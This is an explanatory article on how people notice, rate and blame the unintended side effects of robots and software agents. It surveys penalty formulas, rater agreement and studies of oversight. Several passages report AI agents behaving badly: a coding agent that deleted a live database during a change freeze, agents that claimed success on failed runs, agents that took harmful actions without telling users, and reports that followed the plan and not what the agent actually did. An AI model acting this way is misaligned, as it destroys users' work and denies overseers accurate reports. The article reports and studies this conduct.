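# How people judge and tolerate the negative side effects of autonomous agents

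## Negative side effects and how judgments of them are measured

An autonomous agent is a robot or program that chooses its own actions to reach a goal that a person has set. In a standard example from the research, a robot has to push a box across a room to a marked spot as quickly as possible. It plans its route using an internal model of the room, which includes its own position, whether it is pushing the box, and how long each move takes, but omits a rug that lies on the shortest route. The robot therefore pushes the box over the rug and leaves it dirty. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) uses this example to show that an agent can do everything its designer specified and still cause damage.

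Somebody now has to clean the rug. Researchers have used surveys and experiments to ask people questions such as whether they would mind doing so and whether they would have preferred a slower robot, because the answers determine what the robot ought to do next time.

### What counts as a negative side effect

A negative side effect is an undesired effect of an agent's actions that occurs in addition to the effects its task calls for. Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects*, a public repository of cases from deployed systems, opens with nearly the same definition. Technical papers tend to define the term more narrowly. The 2022 paper on the box-pushing robot requires the effect to be missing from the agent's model, and Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, also require it to be immediate. If a robot nudged a pipe on Monday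 and the pipe leaked on Friday, the leak would not meet the 2024 definition, though few householders would make that distinction. The most important requirement, shared by every version, is that the effect be undesired. Dirt on a rug is a negative side effect only because someone doesn't want it there.

Negative side effects differ from task failure, such as when a box never arrives, and from deliberate misuse, in which somebody attacks the agent or uses it to cause harm. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a 2021 overview of the field by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, excludes both system failure and adversarial attack.

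A side effect is harder to distinguish from a wrong objective. An agent with a bad objective is more likely to cause side effects, but a sound objective can produce them too. In the overview's example, self-driving cars in Boston had a rule against running into obstacles and stopped for gulls that would not leave the road. Users would endorse the rule, but the cars lacked the knowledge that edging forward startles gulls into moving, which engineers later added. The example is not entirely clean, since a car stuck behind a gull is also failing at its task, so the rug example illustrates the distinction better.

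Software agents also cause side effects. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite a coding agent from Replit that deleted a founder's live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. They sorted 695 incidents by what broke down between the person and the agent, which is distinct from the resulting harm. In the Replit case, the harm was the lost data, and the breakdown was that the founder had no chance to intervene and learned of the deletion only after it was complete.

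The 2021 overview classifies side effects by seven properties.

| Property | Possible values | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A car that splashes a pedestrian is a nuisance; a car that misses a construction worker's hand signal is a danger. |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Fresh paint covers a mark on a wall; nothing restores a broken vase. |
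| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | A car can go around one puddle, but not if every road to the destination has puddles. |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A box-pushing robot rarely dirties a rug in a bare hall and often does so in a house full of rugs. |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | Driving fast through a puddle always throws up water; a robot that slips may scratch the wall only one time in five. |
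| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot's camera may register the scratch, part of it, or nothing. |
| Exclusivity | Blocks the task or does not | The car behind the gull does not arrive; the robot that dirties the rug still delivers its box. |

An engineer with a good enough simulator could determine most of these properties without consulting anyone, but judging severity requires asking people. Even when a side effect such as a scratch is observable, the robot may have no information that it is unwelcome. Reversibility also depends on who does the repairs, since a robot that can mark a wall usually cannot repaint it.

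Most of the algorithms in this field deal with side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous, follow predictably from an action, and do not interfere with the agent's task. The overview conjectures, without giving a count, that many real side effects are serious enough to need attention but not serious enough to withdraw the product. If this is right, it is also the range of severity in which people's opinions matter most, since no survey is needed to establish that a car must detect a construction worker.

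### Where human judgment enters the calculation

Agents of this kind usually plan with a Markov decision process. This is a mathematical description made up of the possible situations (states), the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. Anand and Saisubramanian bring side effects into the reward:

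R(s, a) = θ₁·R_task(s, a) + θ₂·R_penalty(s, a)

Here, s is the current state and a is the action being considered. R_task is the reward for progress on the assigned task. R_penalty is the penalty function, which gives each action in each state a penalty for the side effects it causes. The fixed weights θ₁ and θ₂ set how much each part counts. Some authors write penalties as positive numbers and minimize the whole sum.

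Suppose the straight route to the goal takes ten moves, two of them over the rug, and the detour takes fourteen. Each move adds 1 to a route's total, and both weights are 1. With a penalty of 5 for every move on the rug, the straight route totals 10 + 10 = 20 and the detour totals 14, so the robot goes around. With a penalty of 1, the straight route totals 12 and the robot goes over the rug. The room and the task are the same in both cases, and the only change is in the penalty, which represents somebody's opinion of a dirty rug.

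A weighted sum needs time and dirt in the same currency, and there is no obvious exchange rate between them. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, got around this by putting the task first and side effects second, with an allowance between the two. They call the allowance slack. A policy π is acceptable if

V\*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) ≤ δ

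V\*(s₀) is the largest total task reward that the agent can expect from the starting state s₀, and V^π(s₀) is the total it can expect if it follows policy π. The difference between them is the expected reward lost by following π. The slack δ is the largest loss allowed in order to reduce side effects. Among the policies that stay within this limit, the agent chooses the one with the lowest side-effect penalty.

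In the rug example, with a reward of −1 per move, the best possible total is −10 and the detour earns −14, a loss of 4. A slack of 4 therefore allows the detour, but a slack of 3 rules it out, however dirty the rug gets. In an example from *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021), the best plan costs 10 and the slack is 5, so any plan that costs between 10 and 15 is acceptable. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) applies the same condition to a robot that has to plan again after its user has rearranged the room, and measures the slack from the best result in the original room.

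An algorithm can calculate the smallest slack that avoids all side effects. It solves the task once with every action available and once without the harmful actions, then takes the difference. In the rug example the answer is 4. If rugs cover every route, the second problem has no solution, the algorithm returns infinity, and a person has to choose the slack. A person also has to step in when the calculated slack is more than they will accept. Saisubramanian and colleagues concede in the 2022 paper that the agent will use all its slack even when the last part reduces harm only slightly.

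Tolerance is how much of a side effect a person says or shows they will accept. The 2022 paper makes the size of the penalty depend on the user's tolerance, and its authors expect the slack to reflect it as well. But someone in a hurry may hate a dirty rug and still refuse to wait for the detour, so a survey question about "tolerance" could be measuring either their dislike of the side effect or their unwillingness to wait.

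Penalties can also make software agents less effective at their tasks. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes agents built on language models that grant favors to one team, sometimes at the expense of another team that is absent. With a penalty on harmful favors, the harmful share in a set of trap situations fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favors granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the requesting team's success dropped by the same amount. Whether a loss of seven percentage points is acceptable is a judgment about slack that cannot be made from the experiment alone.

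### Scales, questions, choices and labels

Researchers have measured these judgments with a few simple instruments. In a 2021 survey, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein asked users to score their tolerance from 1 to 5. Such a scale captures degree and lets researchers compare two effects rated by the same person. But it has no unit, so one person's 3 may be another's 4, and neither score can be converted into the number of extra minutes a robot may spend on a detour.

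The same survey also asked whether participants were willing to tolerate particular effects. Yes/no questions give an easily understood figure, the share of people who say they would tolerate an effect. They don't show how close each person was to giving the other answer, and responses can depend on how the question describes the effect. Both instruments record stated attitudes toward imagined effects, such as water on a wall that the participant never has to wipe. Saisubramanian's slides list another question that is closer to slack, whether people would tolerate less efficient behavior such as a longer route.

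Pairwise choices ask participants to weigh a trade-off directly. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) showed people two plans for repairing damage that an agent had done on a computer and asked which was better. Participants also rated the plans on eight five-point scales, including speed and the avoidance of new harms. The researchers needed both kinds of answer to estimate how strongly each quality influenced the choice. However, a choice does not show whether both options were fine or both were terrible. Anand and Saisubramanian's ranking format has this limitation. When two actions are equally safe or equally unsafe, the format calls for a random pick, and the agent then treats the picked action as acceptable and the other as unacceptable, so a harmless action can end up in the training data as a bad one.

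A severity label is a person's classification of an effect, typically as none, mild or severe. Programs can use these labels more directly than other measures, because each label can be converted into a penalty. The labeler does not say how much worse a severe effect is than a mild one, so researchers have to choose the size of each penalty.

Other feedback formats carry less information or require more guesswork:

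- **Approval** reduces the answer to yes or no. A strict approver rejects mild and severe effects alike, so the agent cannot tell them apart, and a lenient one lets every mild effect through.
- **Correction** means that a person stops the agent and names a better action. The agent then assumes that every other action in that state is unacceptable.
- **Demonstration** leads the agent to treat any departure from the person's example as harmful, even if the person merely happened to take a different and equally clean route.

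Anand and Saisubramanian assume that human feedback, when it comes, is immediate and accurate. This assumption is convenient for testing an algorithm, but it needs evidence as a description of people. One way to start is to check whether two people give the same effect the same label.

### Cohen's kappa

The share of identical labels overstates agreement, because two people who labeled at random would still match some of the time. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

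κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In this formula pₒ is the observed share of matching labels and pₑ is the share expected if each person kept their own overall mix of labels but assigned them independently of the other. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and negative values are possible. Suppose Ana and Ben each label the same 100 side effects:

| | Ben: none | Ben: mild | Ben: severe | Ana's total |
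|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: none** | 50 | 8 | 2 | 60 |
| **Ana: mild** | 8 | 14 | 3 | 25 |
| **Ana: severe** | 2 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| **Ben's total** | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |

They match on 50 + 14 + 10 = 74 effects, so pₒ = 0.74. Chance alone would give 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.445. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.445) / (1 − 0.445), or about 0.53, which counts as moderate on a common verbal scale that runs from "poor" to "almost perfect". In Wang and colleagues' study, two authors reached a kappa of 0.85 when they independently decided whether 50 incidents belonged in the collection and, if not, why. They worked from written criteria, which people don't have when they are asked how bad a dirty rug is.

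Plain kappa treats a disagreement between "none" and "severe" the same as one between "none" and "mild". Severity labels and rating-scale points are ordered, and *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* distinguishes ordered categories from unordered ones. A weighted kappa can account for this order. If a one-step disagreement counts half as much as a two-step one, Ana and Ben's score rises to 0.59.

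Kappa also depends heavily on how common each label is, so *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against comparing values across studies. Suppose two people check 100 actions. They agree that 90 are harmless and 2 are harmful, but disagree on the other 8, with each person calling 4 of them harmful. They agree 92% of the time, but their kappa is only 0.29. Side effects can be rare, so a low kappa may partly reflect how few the sample contains.

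The statistic works for exactly two sets of labels, which can come from two people. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing medical AI, points out that they can also come from one person who labels the same material twice. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. None of these figures measures accuracy, since two people who make the same mistake every time have a kappa of 1.

### Early research on side effects

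The comparison with medicine came early. Jameson (2009), in *Understanding and Dealing With Usability Side Effects of Intelligent Processing*, argued that intelligence in a computer system can have unwanted consequences unrelated to its benefits, much as a drug can. Jameson examined each kind of side effect under four headings: its causes, its consequences for the user, its changes over time, and its prevention. The analysis covered nine classes:

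- having to switch applications or devices
- having to teach the system
- a narrowing of the user's experience
- poor aesthetics or timing
- having to learn new things
- too little control over the style of interaction
- threats to privacy
- behavior that is hard to predict or understand
- imperfect performance

Most of the side effects Jameson described affect the user, whereas later research looked at effects on objects such as rugs and vases. Jameson also considered how side effects change over time, which the later formulas mostly leave out. Many fade as users gain experience, but the narrowing of experience tends to get worse. The article drew on earlier essays and on case studies of particular systems. In one case study, people had to leave their usual text editor to use an intelligent one, and they tended to do so only for complicated jobs.

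Research on the side effects of autonomous agents grew after 2016, when Amodei and colleagues included them in a list of concrete problems in AI safety. The methods that followed relied on assumptions about what people mind. Krakovna and colleagues (2019) penalized departures from a baseline state of the environment, which can also penalize changes people would welcome. Shah and colleagues (2019) inferred preferences from the state of a room before the robot starts, assuming that its occupants have already arranged it to suit themselves. The 2020 work on slack assumed that users have a tolerance for side effects and can state it as a number. These assumptions were reasonable guesses. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein ran their 2021 survey to check their own assumptions that users want fewer side effects even when safety is not at stake and are willing to rearrange their surroundings to reduce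 them.

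## Which unintended effects people notice

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein described each side effect to the participants in their 2021 survey, so nobody had to notice one unprompted. Most research on attitudes toward side effects works this way. In their study of harm recovery, Li and colleagues had participants read an account of the damage before watching two agents try to repair it. Researchers can use these methods to measure how much people mind an effect, but not how many would have noticed it on their own.

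Outside a survey, people have to notice a side effect before they can judge it. They may miss a scratch that an agent leaves on a wall because it is out of sight or appears late. They may also blame something else for the scratch, or see it and find nothing wrong. In each case the agent receives no complaint, and its designer has to decide how to interpret that.

### When silence counts as approval

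The simplest rule is to treat anything that nobody objects to as acceptable. The oversight experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) used this rule. Participants watched videos of an agent carrying out eight tasks. Letting a video play counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about dark patterns, which are interface designs that manipulate users. A participant who overlooked a dark pattern therefore gave the same response as one who noticed it and didn't care.

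Suppose a household robot causes 100 harmful events in a month. The family notices 60 of them and objects every time. If silence counts as approval, the robot labels the other 40 safe, so 40% of the harmful events enter its training data with the wrong label. More generally, if d is the share of harmful events that people notice and q is the share of noticed events to which they object,

share of harmful events labeled safe = 1 − d·q

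In the example, d is 0.6 and q is 1. If the family is busy and comments on only seven in ten of the events it notices, q falls to 0.7 and the share labeled safe rises to 58%.

These errors are hard to find afterward. If the robot also did 900 harmless things that month, its data would contain 940 actions labeled safe, and 40 of those labels (4.3%) would be wrong. Someone who spot-checked those labels would find nearly all of them correct.

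Whether the errors change the robot's behavior depends on how close the decision was. In the earlier rug example, the robot takes the detour whenever the penalty for each move on the rug is above 2. Suppose it learns the penalty by averaging responses, counting an objection as 5 and silence as 0. At a detection rate of 60%, the average is 3, and the robot still takes the detour. Below 40%, the average drops under 2, and the robot drives over the rug.

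Averaging also relies on people missing events at random. If the family always sees the hall rug but never the one under the bed, the robot learns the full penalty for the first and no penalty for the second. Another year of feedback with the same gap would not correct the error.

### Effects out of sight

People who delegate work to a software agent often see only its final report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with the logs of 5,115 real coding sessions. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. A language model given only the report reconstructed the session's mix of actions with a mean score of 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

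A summary has to leave most things out, so 9% would be enough if it included what the developer most needed to know. About 0.3% of the actions in the collection matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. A developer would want to hear about those and not about every file the agent opened, but the study gives no separate figure for how often they were reported. More worryingly, the further agents departed from their stated plans, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of the log. Since plans seldom include side effects, a report that follows the plan is likely to omit them.

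Failures often go unreported too. In *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for agents that operate a computer through its screen, the agent ended 64 of 71 failed runs by claiming that the task was complete, and ended none by admitting failure. *SEAM* (2026) comes closer to studying side effects, with tasks in which a fact about a person on one page makes an action on another page harmful. In three sets of runs, the agent took the harmful action without telling the user in 76.7%, 50.3% and 14.5% of cases. In every set, it took the action and mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

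Showing users the entire log solves the problem of missing information but leaves them to work out which entries matter. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work of web agents, describes logs that list every click, abandoned search and failed attempt without indicating which are important.

### Late effects and misplaced blame

When damage appears some time after the action that caused it, a person may notice the damage and still give the agent the wrong feedback. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this problem with a naval strategy game. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, the player decided how to divide five aircraft between defending a carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser, DefenseAI, recommended how many aircraft should defend, and another, OffenseAI, recommended how many should attack.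 The player saw a final score at the end of each game.

The researchers recruited 30 people and analyzed data from 26, each of whom played six test games. Half of these players saw a confidence score beside each recommendation. The order of difficulty varied between players. Everyone received well-trained advisers in the medium and hard games and poorly trained ones in the easy games.

Results depended mainly on the timing of defense. Sending defenders late and a few at a time earned the highest scores, but DefenseAI tended to recommend sending them immediately and together. After a bad game, many players kept their defensive strategy and delayed their attack instead. The outcome of the previous game significantly affected how often players changed the timing of their attacks (p = 0.002). Parakh and Feigh concluded that players were correcting the wrong part of their play and misjudging which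 adviser was responsible.

The researchers give no percentage for how often players blamed the wrong adviser, and their design could not easily have produced one because they inferred blame from changes in play. After each game they asked players whether either adviser had made a completely incorrect suggestion, but they did not analyze the answers. To explain the delayed attacks, they suggest that players blamed their losses on weak defense and held aircraft in reserve. If so, those players had identified the right problem but chosen a poor remedy. The experiment also had no group with immediate feedback, and players could see a running score throughout, so it cannot show how much of the confusion came from delayed feedback. It does show that people can respond to a bad outcome by correcting something that hardly contributed to it.

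People have trouble tracing a failure to its source even when they have the full record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compared the step that human annotators had marked as decisive in failed runs with the point where the error entered. The annotators often chose a later step, when the mistaken belief was already in the agent's plan. Feedback on that later step would penalize an action that was reasonable given what came before it.

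When a commercial agent fails, users sometimes blame something else. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people who were new to such agents use two of them, Operator and Manus, to plan a holiday, make slides or budget $2,000. Fourteen ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. When this happened, Operator usually froze without an error message, and many users could not tell that it had stalled. Others noticed the lack of progress but blamed incompatible websites, their computers' security settings, or their own mistakes.

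Some participants also mistakenly thought they had to do the whole task themselves when Operator prompted them to take over and sign in to a slide editor. Shome and colleagues do not count how many users missed an error. Whenever progress stopped, the interviewer asked participants what they thought was happening, so people working alone might notice less.

### Errors in plain view

Some experiments have measured how often people find a mistake when the evidence is in front of them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, participants asked a web agent whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of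 them reached the correct answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. The interface had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

The researchers then gave participants finished tasks and varied how the interface summarized the agent's work. Participants identified 39% of incorrect answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the ranking is tentative. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. In a final study, the researchers built the checklist into a full interface. Overall accuracy changed little, from 73% to 77%, but participants' confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8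 on a seven-point scale.

One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes but said nothing, having decided that five was good enough, so a learner that counted this silence as approval would have been right.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed the detection process in more detail. They gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke a written requirement. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The table shows how far participants got along the main route to a fix.

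| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, so they spotted at least 32 of the 71, or 45%. This figure measures noticing better than the 39% they fixed. Nearly everybody checked something, and the most common reason they missed a defect was that they checked the wrong things, such as rerunning an example that the code already handled. Participants produced the revealing evidence but failed to understand it in only five cases.

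Participants' confidence did not reliably show whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The rate of successful fixes ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so no single detection rate would apply to other kinds of error.

Recent experience seemed to affect whether participants noticed silent defects. They fixed 12 of the 24 that came immediately after a failure the checks had exposed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. If it holds up, people will give a usually well-behaved agent their least reliable feedback on the rare occasions when it does harm. More supervision may not solve this, since Chen (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, concluded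 that oversight depends less on maximizing human involvement than on alerting people to decisive moments while they can still intervene.

Both sets of detection rates are for mistakes in work the user had requested. Neither study tested how often people notice unrequested actions, such as deleting a file, so the figures are only a proxy for that rate, which matters most here. It could well be lower, because participants had a question or a list of requirements to check the result against, and a file deleted from some other folder would not contradict either. But people can notice a large enough side effect, such as a missing database, without reading carefully.

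### What designers miss

Designers could anticipate some side effects before users encounter them. For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer science researchers at North American universities about the unintended consequences of their work. Eighteen had experienced at least one after testing or releasing something. All 20 thought it important to consider such consequences, but none did so proactively as part of their research. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

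The researchers mostly reacted to unintended effects after they occurred. One learned of a problem from comments on Reddit and eventually changed research topics. Another released a demonstration that attracted over a million hostile inputs, and spent nights repairing it. Several relied on ethics boards to catch problems, although those boards review risks to study participants, not to society. Some reasoned that research meant to do good was unlikely to do harm.

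Do and colleagues' interviews were about effects on society, which are harder to predict than physical side effects such as a dirty rug, and only some of the participants worked on AI or robots. The interviews also predate the current generation of software agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 developers who use such agents, describes more foresight. These developers revised plans with the agent before it started and configured it to prevent specific mistakes. However, they were supervising a tool in their own trade and guarding against mistakes they already knew about, while Do and colleagues' participants had to imagine what strangers would do with something new.

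## How severe and how blameworthy people judge an effect to be

Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a vase, and the owner presses a button marked "unacceptable". The owner could be judging the damage (the vase was valuable), the wrongness of the action (the robot should not have gone so close to it), or who is to blame (the manufacturer should never have sold a robot that cannot detect glass). The button press doesn't show which judgment the owner made.

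People's judgments of how severe the damage is, whether the action was wrong, and who is to blame often differ. Suppose a robot breaks its owner's vase. If it swerved into the vase to avoid a toddler, the damage is just as severe, but few people would call the swerve wrong. If it sped past the vase and missed, there is no damage, but the owner may still object to the speed. If the owner had covered the robot's camera, the robot broke the vase, but the owner deserves the blame.

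The judgment about damage is the only one of these that a penalty function needs. Wrongness also depends on what else the agent could have done, and blame depends on what the agent knew and who was in charge of it.

### Ratings of inconvenient and harmful behavior

Studies of robots often ask people how acceptable a behavior is, so the ratings reflect both the damage and the rater's opinion of everything else the robot did. Sorokoletova and Iocchi (2024), in *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning*, tested software that plans a robot's route around people. They showed physicians at Sant'Andrea Hospital in Rome ten videos of the robot in simulated wards, doorways and corridors. Forty participants rated its behavior in each video from 1 (absolutely unacceptable) to 5 (perfect).

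The robot was sometimes a nuisance. It followed a person through a crowd, stopped among staff running to an emergency, and blocked somebody's way in a narrow corridor. Physicians still gave it an average acceptability of 81.7%. This figure is the mean grade as a percentage of the top grade, or about 4.1 out of 5, not the share of physicians who found the robot acceptable. The scale starts at 1, so the lowest possible score was 20%. If a grade of 1 counted as zero, the average would be about 77%.

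The grades hardly varied with the situation. They averaged 81.5% in medical settings and 81.9% elsewhere, and 81.5% in crowds compared with 81.8% with one moving person. Nobody gave any video less than a 3. Sorokoletova and Iocchi found this encouraging because the physicians were no more cautious about emergencies than about ordinary doorways.

The result is less helpful for designing a penalty. A robot that learned from these grades would treat stopping in the path of an emergency team as no worse than passing someone in a wide corridor. The physicians may have believed that, or they may have been grading the robot in general. They were also watching simulations, so no real person had to walk around the robot. In separate trials of the emergency scenario, the robot succeeded in only five of ten runs and hit someone at least once, but the researchers don't mention any collisions among the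 inconveniences they describe when discussing the grades.

Other research has found that judgments vary more, including with who caused the damage. *Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the difference* (Hidalgo, 2021) reports that when an action physically hurts someone, people usually think it more harmful if a machine did it than if a person did. If so, severity ratings partly reflect who acted, even when people are asked only about harm.

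The circumstances of the harm also matter. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, collected 62 stories about moral dilemmas from four earlier papers and asked 25 people about each one. The question was whether the main character's act was morally permissible, and on 29 of the stories opinion was close to evenly split. The earlier research had identified five influences on such judgments:

- whether the harm was a means to the goal or a side effect
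- whether it was avoidable or would have happened anyway
- whether the main character or somebody else benefited
- whether the main character used personal force
- whether the main character acted on the victim or on the thing that caused the harm

These stories are about choosing who lives, which is very different from dirtying a rug, and permissibility is a judgment of wrongness. Still, the influence of avoidability could distort a learned penalty. A planner already accounts for avoidability because it compares the available routes, and a penalty that every route incurs doesn't change its choice. If people also label unavoidable damage as milder, avoidability counts twice. A robot that learned about rugs in a house where they covered every route would then underrate the damage in a house with a clear detour.

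None of these studies varied whether anyone could repair the damage. Most engineers and owners would probably favor a higher penalty for a broken vase than for a mark that fresh paint can cover, but the ratings do not show how much higher it should be. There is also little evidence on how judgments depend on who bears the harm, because the dilemmas varied who benefited but not who suffered. One comparison comes from two experiments on side effects that people caused.

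### Knobe's side-effect effect

In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe tested whether people regard a foreseen side effect as intentional. He had 78 people in a Manhattan park read a short story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants profit. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. Half the participants read the same story with "harm" replaced by "help".

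Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about help said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern when he gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who sends a squad to take a hill. The lieutenant doesn't care that the move will put the soldiers in the line of fire or, in the other version, take them out of it.

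Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, presented the chairman story to a random sample of the German population and found an even larger gap.

| Experiment | Participants | Called the harmful effect intentional | Called the helpful effect intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman, New York | 78 | 82% | 23% |
| Lieutenant, New York | 42 | 77% | 30% |
| Chairman, Germany | 2,295 | 90.5% | 7.5% |

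Similar shares of participants called the harm intentional in Knobe's two experiments, although the victims were very different. This is weak evidence that who or what is harmed makes little difference to judgments of intention, because only about 20 people read each version of the military story and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Knobe reported blame only for both stories combined, so the two can't be compared on blame.

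On a scale from 0 to 6, participants gave the chairman and the lieutenant an average of 4.8 for blame when the side effect was harmful and 1.4 for praise when it was helpful. The more blame or praise people gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional (a correlation of 0.53). In Germany, on a scale from 1 to 6, blame averaged 5.34 among people who thought the harm was intentional and 3.70, still slightly above the midpoint, among those who did not. People can therefore blame somebody for a side effect without thinking it was intentional.

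A robot that learns from praise and complaints would receive similarly lopsided feedback. Its owner might complain about a dirty rug but say nothing when the robot happens to push a toy out of a doorway. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper on robot errors, reports a related asymmetry in which people credit a larger group for good events than they blame for bad ones, perhaps because giving praise carries little risk, while a false accusation can seriously harm the accuser.

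### Explanations and objections

The finding is well established. *The Knobe Effect*, a review, lists replications with other stories, in other cultures and with children. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what causes the effect and have proposed several explanations.

Knobe's own explanation is that people first judge the side effect to be bad, and this judgment affects whether they call it intentional. In a later version, which Knobe described to the magazine Yale Scientific, people compare the chairman with what they would expect of a decent person. He is equally indifferent whether he harms or helps the environment, but he seems shockingly willing to harm it because a decent person would be reluctant to, and unwilling to help it because a decent person would be glad to.

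The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that, in conversation, saying the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally sounds like an excuse for him. People who want to blame him therefore say he did it "intentionally", whatever they believe about his state of mind. As Knobe noted in a reply, Adams and Steadman accepted the finding about ordinary language but doubted that it revealed anything about the concept of intention.

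Others suspect that the wish to blame the chairman distorts a judgment that should be purely factual. Still others think respondents fill in details the story leaves out, such as attitudes that would make the chairman more blameworthy.

Schmidt-Petri and colleagues argue that the effect almost certainly has no single true explanation, because some people do not show it and its strength varies between groups. For example, the gap was about 20 percentage points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among native Germans, and about 11 points larger among managers than among other people. But one mechanism could operate more strongly in some people than in others, so this variation does not rule out a single explanation. The researchers also compared many characteristics without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they describe the group differences as exploratory.

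For feedback on agents, which of these explanations is right matters less than the fact that the chairman hears about the harm in advance and says he doesn't care. A robot whose model of the room doesn't include the rug has had no such warning and expressed no such attitude. Knobe's percentages should apply to machines only if people think the machine knew what would happen and are willing to judge a machine in these terms.

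### Putting a machine in the human's place

Ordinary people readily blame robots, though many philosophers consider this absurd. In experiments by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, 60 to 70% of participants were comfortable blaming an artificial agent for breaking a moral norm. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) review this research and find that people blame machines more than they blame humans in some situations and less in others.

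People sometimes judge robots and humans differently when either can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Participants in one study thought it less wrong for a robot than for a human to divert the trolley, and they blamed a robot more than a human for doing nothing. In a later version, participants blamed a robot that looked human about as much as a person, but blamed less humanlike machines more for failing to act. They judged the acts of all these agents equally wrong.

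Studies conflict on whether people blame an AI driver more than a human driver for an accident. Two found that people blamed the AI driver more for the same harm, and in one of them the gap widened as the harm became more severe. Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021) cites an experiment in which people blamed a self-driving car less than a human driver for hitting a pedestrian, though almost half of the participants still considered the autopilot blameworthy.

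*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) compared how much people blamed human and robot advisers who recommended either acting or not acting in a moral dilemma. Mean blame for advising action was 3.30 for the human and 4.16 for the robot, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation with a margin of error that included zero. For advising inaction, the means were 3.39 and 5.26, a gap of a little over half a standard deviation. It remained unclear whether the size of the gap depended on the kind of advice.

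Stuart and Kneer's own experiment is closer to side effects. They told 513 people about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not. Then either a dry season left many local people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody suffered. Each participant read one of the 12 combinations (about 43 people per combination) and rated wrongness and blame separately, from 1 to 7.

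The table shows how much each factor affected the ratings, measured by partial eta squared. This is the variation due to a factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. It ranges from 0 (no effect) to 1.

| What varied | Effect on wrongness | Effect on blame |
|---|---|---|
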